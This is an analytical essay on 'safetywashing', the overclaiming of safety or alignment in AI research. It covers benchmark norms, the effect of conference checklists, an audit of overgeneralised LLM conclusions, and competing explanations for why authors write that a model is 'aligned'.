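Adam Scholl's July 2022 forum post *Safetywashing*, which shares its title with the later paper, adapted the word "greenwashing". By Scholl's account, the oil company Chevron spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected people to misrepresent their projects in the same way as AI alignment attracted more money and attention. His one example from AI was a company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He had read only the company's website, and his Chevron figures came from a book critical of corporations.

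Scholl didn't think everyone involved was lying. Hotels save on laundry when guests reuse their towels, but he was sure that some of the signs asking them to do so came from people who cared about the environment. An incentive can make a claim more common even if everyone who makes it is sincere. One commenter gave their own experience as an example. They had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy at the European Parliament, and later concluded that they had wanted work that looked like a contribution to safety, with only a strained idea of how it would help.

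People disagree about whether sincere overclaims count as safetywashing. In another discussion, a participant argued that "accidental safetywashing" makes no more sense than accidental first-degree murder, whereas Ren and colleagues think people can safetywash unintentionally. Intent matters a great deal when accusing someone, but a sincere overclaim misleads readers as much as a deliberate one.

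The 2024 paper names three sources of safetywashing. Work by safety teams or famous safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default, even if it would look like an ordinary capability paper with different authors and some reframing. Companies report safety scores that rise with capability because they want to appear responsible, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Researchers also describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

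All three are plausible, but Ren and colleagues don't measure any of them. They didn't, for instance, compare grant applications with the papers that followed or ask readers to classify papers with the authors' names removed. The public-relations argument also fits the companies' record rather loosely, because only two of the developers in Chalkidis's survey claimed to have captured "human values", though the others presumably wanted good publicity too.

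### Why voluntary norms give way

Ren and colleagues also argue that voluntary rules about how to use a benchmark don't last. One of their examples is corruption robustness, which is how well an image classifier works on blurred or noisy pictures. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes on every kind of picture, so early researchers in this area proposed metrics that control for general accuracy.

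One way to separate robustness from accuracy is to count only the mistakes that the corruption adds. Suppose an old classifier gets 20% of clean pictures wrong and 50% of blurred ones, and a new classifier gets 10% and 42% wrong. The new one makes fewer mistakes on blurred pictures, but blurring adds 32 points to its error rate, compared with 30 for the old one, so it is more accurate without being more robust. According to Ren and colleagues, later work drifted from controlled metrics towards evaluations that track capability more closely.

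Ren and colleagues' other example is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ accuracy as a safety result, despite how the benchmark's creators had presented it. They conclude that a benchmark's creators can state clear norms of use that almost nobody reinforces.

These cases show that norms can fail, but they are weaker evidence about why. Ren and colleagues call the use of BBQ a "mistake", which a hurried team could make by copying whichever figure other reports give. They also mention a norm that has held up better, which is that researchers comparing methods for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data commonly keep the model constant. Ren and colleagues expect a norm to come under strong pressure when a metric is very popular and closely tracks capability. A handful of chosen examples can't settle whether that is right, but following a few dozen benchmarks over several years could test it.

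The critics prefer a benchmark with the control built into the score, so that developers can't quietly drop the control. However, their recommendations that authors report capability correlations and avoid misleading claims are also voluntary norms, and they ask people who gain from broad claims to stop making such claims. Someone who introduces a safety benchmark and reports an 80% correlation with capability gives reviewers a reason to think the benchmark redundant. If the incentive argument is right, appeals to authors' restraint will mostly fail.

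### What happened when researchers had forms to fill in

The x-risk sheet of Hendrycks and Mazeika was an early attempt to improve on restraint. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The sheet is a form on which researchers explain how their work is intended to reduce such risks from advanced AI, state which hazards it directly affects, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Their paper includes completed sheets for five other papers as examples.

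In a comment on Scholl's post, Hendrycks recommended the form to anyone claiming that a paper reduces existential risk, and said his group now included it in its papers. *Representation Engineering*, which he co-wrote, includes the form. His group's use of it doesn't show whether other groups adopted it.

A commenter compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running an experiment. In the commenter's experience, most students did what they had planned and then bent the answers to fit just before the deadline. The commenter feared that the sheets would increase safetywashing, because researchers could describe some remote scenario in which almost any AI paper helped. One of Hendrycks's colleagues replied that authors already make such claims to funders, and that a written answer at least gives critics something specific to attack. The colleague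 would require sheets only when researchers say their paper is about safety or want safety funding for it.

Conference checklists have since tested the commenter's fear on a large scale. In 2020, language-processing conferences introduced a compulsory reproducibility checklist. Authors had to state whether their paper included items such as the number of parameters in each model, but they didn't have to include those items. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences. They found signs that authors reported more about model settings, efficiency and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced, but the improvement may then have stalled.

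The size of the improvement is uncertain because researchers had checked the earlier papers by hand, while the later figures are authors' own answers. Those answers can be generous. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said that 38.8% of submissions came with code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. In the checklist data, authors claimed to link to code for 45.9% of submissions. If they exaggerated at the same rate, the true share was about

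$$45.9\% \times \frac{27.7}{38.8} \approx 32.8\%$$

Magnusson and colleagues also measure what authors gain by being open, which the safetywashing critique does not. Reviewers rated submissions with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a five-point scale, than submissions without it, but the two groups had nearly the same chance of acceptance. Conferences accepted 28.9% of submissions that presented new data but neither shared it nor described how it was collected, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. Papers with and without code differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of openness, but they suggest that reviewers notice openness and give little credit for it.

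The current checklist also covers ethics and social impact. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied it after EMNLP 2025, a large conference, published the answers for 3,214 accepted papers. In the main track, authors complied much more often with questions about their experiments than with questions about risks or human participants. By Jinnath and Zhao's count, 53% dismissed the question of whether they had discussed potential risks. Some of the others cited a "Limitations" section that dealt only with technical problems.

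Authors who answer "no" are supposed to give a reason, and about 45% of these reasons were either blank or no more than ten words long. A short reason can be a good one, such as "we collected no data". But 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists also contained contradictions, such as denying that the authors had used or created any datasets or software and then claiming to have documented them. Contradictions on that scale are hard to explain except by carelessness. *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier checklist assistant, had already observed that authors often leave the form until the last moment.

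The commenter was therefore right about box-ticking, but the checklists had some use. They seem to have worked best for collecting definite facts that authors already had, and worst for prompting reflection. A compulsory box for a capability correlation and a list of models should therefore work better than a question about whether the authors have overclaimed. Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum length for justifications, which would probably produce longer boilerplate. Their suggestion that reviewers scrutinise the answers about risk is better, though reviewers may not have the time.

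This evidence supports the strongest form of the enforcement explanation. Authors write "aligned" because reviewers don't send papers back for it, and a rule that somebody checked would change their wording whatever their motives. The current checklist has no question about whether an abstract claims more than the experiments support. The safetywashing paper appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 Datasets and Benchmarks Track, whose organisers could have required submissions of new safety benchmarks to follow the paper's main recommendation.

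### The 2026 audit of capability claims

Broad claims are also common in a related literature where authors have little to gain from looking safe. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than the model tested (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Generalizing from one model to all AI resembles calling a model "aligned with human values" on the basis of a refusal test.

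Many of these broad conclusions are unflattering, such as the audit's invented example, "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", which no company would want as publicity. Gringras and Salahshoor also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available, which might happen if authors picked weak models to get a striking failure. The difference was −0.29 points on a capability index, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so the data didn't support the prediction. They suggest that authors may generalise because they think one model represents the rest, because abstracts usually read that way, or because they want attention, but they can't tell which from the audit.

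The audit does help with the question of cost. The median paper tested a model about one generation behind the best one available, and the audit lists cost, access and publication delays as possible reasons. But many papers also left out facts that cost nothing to report. Among papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve, only 18.4% gave the date of the tests. Where the model had an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. A language model extracted these figures and people checked samples, but only enormous errors would change the conclusion that many papers omitted these facts.

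Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting standard, VERSIO-AI v1.2. The three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. Journals could require them at submission, reviewers could check that the tested configuration supports the conclusion, and funders could demand disclosure and pay for access to better models. The standard is still a draft, open for comment.

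The evidence that reporting guidelines help is mixed. Medicine has many reporting guidelines for AI studies, and 28% of its papers gave a test date, compared with 5% in coding. But coding papers were more likely to report every applicable setting (2.4% against 1.3%). Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier study of medical papers in highly ranked journals, in which 50.9% gave the date. Those journals may enforce better reporting, or they may attract more careful authors.

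### Cost, search terms and unsettled measures

Cost is a serious explanation for why papers omit correlations. Researchers can try a new safety test on a few models cheaply, but a useful correlation requires at least 20 models and a capability score for each. Even well-organised projects cut costs. Gringras and Salahshoor replaced the model planned for their audit with one that cost about 7% as much, partly to save money. The capability scores that Desai and colleagues released should make that half of the work cheaper.

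But cost can't explain the wording, since replacing "aligned with human values" with "preference-tuned" in the sample abstract would require no new experiments. It also can't explain why rich companies now disclose less about their preference data than they used to.

Authors may also hold back because the measure is unsettled, and a correlation can change considerably with the choice of models and scoring rule. A reviewer can hardly insist on a number if nobody has agreed which models to include. This is a good reason to report a range or wait for a standard set of models, but not to leave out capability altogether.

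Authors may also keep using "alignment" because it is the established term, even if none of them wants to exaggerate. People find papers by searching for familiar words. Gringras and Salahshoor searched titles for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then estimated from a sample that they had found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two subject areas. Dönmez and Falenska likewise found their alignment papers by keyword. If an author writes only "preference-tuned", the next survey may miss the paper, and a conference that lists alignment as a subject area may send it to the wrong reviewers. Each author who keeps using "alignment" also makes it riskier for others to drop the word.

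The people who introduced the term couldn't control its meaning either. Someone involved recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to replace "Friendly AI" with the more neutral "AI alignment". Russell, and later Christiano, meant something different by it, and the groups never agreed on one meaning. This participant has given up on a uniform definition and now asks only that people specify "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" where the distinction matters.

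Wanting a paper to appear in searches is a good reason to put "alignment" in its title or keywords, where the word names a topic, but it doesn't explain why authors write that the model *is aligned*.

### The case for the existing usage

Some researchers would keep that sentence too. Their best argument is that "aligned" never referred only to intentions. The same participant pointed out that an "aligned person" sounds like someone who will behave in the right ways, and that two countries can be aligned without caring about each other. Engineers also align components that have no goals. An opponent replied that it would be strange to call an AI system aligned if it might want to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it.

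The defence that "alignment" can simply mean good behaviour succeeds against anyone who thinks the word must refer to motives. It does less to support the claims in a typical paper, because good behaviour in this sense covers what a system does in the world, and testing it on 500 prompts establishes very little about that.

Another argument is that alignment, like health, comes in degrees. Doctors call a patient healthier without claiming perfect health, and OpenAI called InstructGPT "more aligned" while adding that it was far from fully aligned. This is reasonable as long as the author names the scale. After the sample abstract's training, the model refuses more harmful requests, and in one of the invented revisions it also refuses more harmless ones. Whether it is "more aligned" depends on how much each of these counts, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone how the authors weighed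 them.

Defenders can also say that a paper is entitled to define its terms. Physicists use "work" in a sense that differs from the everyday one, and nobody accuses them of overclaiming. Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment before measuring it, so anyone who read their paper could find out what they meant. But "aligned" lacks the kind of textbook meaning that lets physicists use "work" in an abstract without defining it, so a definition on page three comes too late for many readers.

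A different objection is that the charge of safetywashing could be used to attack people with different priorities. A commenter on another early forum post about safetywashing raised this concern, noting that anybody can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. A researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction weak, and works on biased medical systems instead, is also making AI safer. The post's author agreed that this was a danger. But under the four proposals, researchers would only have to say what their tests measured, which someone working on bias can do as easily as anyone else. They wouldn't have to change their priorities or stop using the word "safety".

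### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and different ones may apply to different proposals. They do lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Claims are broadest where they bring money or publicity, such as grant applications and press releases |
| No enforcement | Practice changes soon after a venue checks for it, and hardly changes elsewhere |
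| Cost | Free changes spread first, and rich laboratories report more correlations than poor ones |
| Search terms | Authors keep "alignment" in titles and keywords but narrow their conclusions |
| Unsettled measures | Reporting rises once researchers agree on a reference set of models |
| Disagreement | Authors keep the word but willingly define it in the abstract when asked |

It would be fairly easy to test whether the burden of calculating capability correlations keeps benchmark developers from reporting them. Researchers could pick half of new safety benchmarks at random and offer to calculate the correlation for their developers. If most developers accepted and published the result whatever it was, the burden was probably the obstacle. If they accepted but published only the low correlations, the incentive argument would look much stronger.

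Defenders of current usage say that readers already understand the word "aligned", and settling the disagreement requires testing this on readers. Researchers could show one group an abstract that calls a model aligned, show another group the same abstract with the definition included, and ask both how the model would behave in untested situations. If both groups expected the same behavior, the defenders would be right.

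For enforcement, the best evidence would come from a conference that introduced a rule while a similar one did not. Suppose the first conference required each abstract to state the evidence for any alignment claim, and the share of abstracts that overclaimed fell from 60% to 35%. Suppose the share at the other conference fell from 58% to 53% over the same period. The estimated effect of the rule would be

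$$(35 - 60) - (53 - 58) = -20 \text{ percentage points}$$

That result would show that enforcement works, but it wouldn't refute the incentive argument, because a rule changes what authors gain by overclaiming. Researchers would also have to look at what the same authors wrote where the rule didn't apply. If "aligned with human values" disappeared from their abstracts but turned up in their press releases and grant applications, the rule would not have removed their motive to overclaim.
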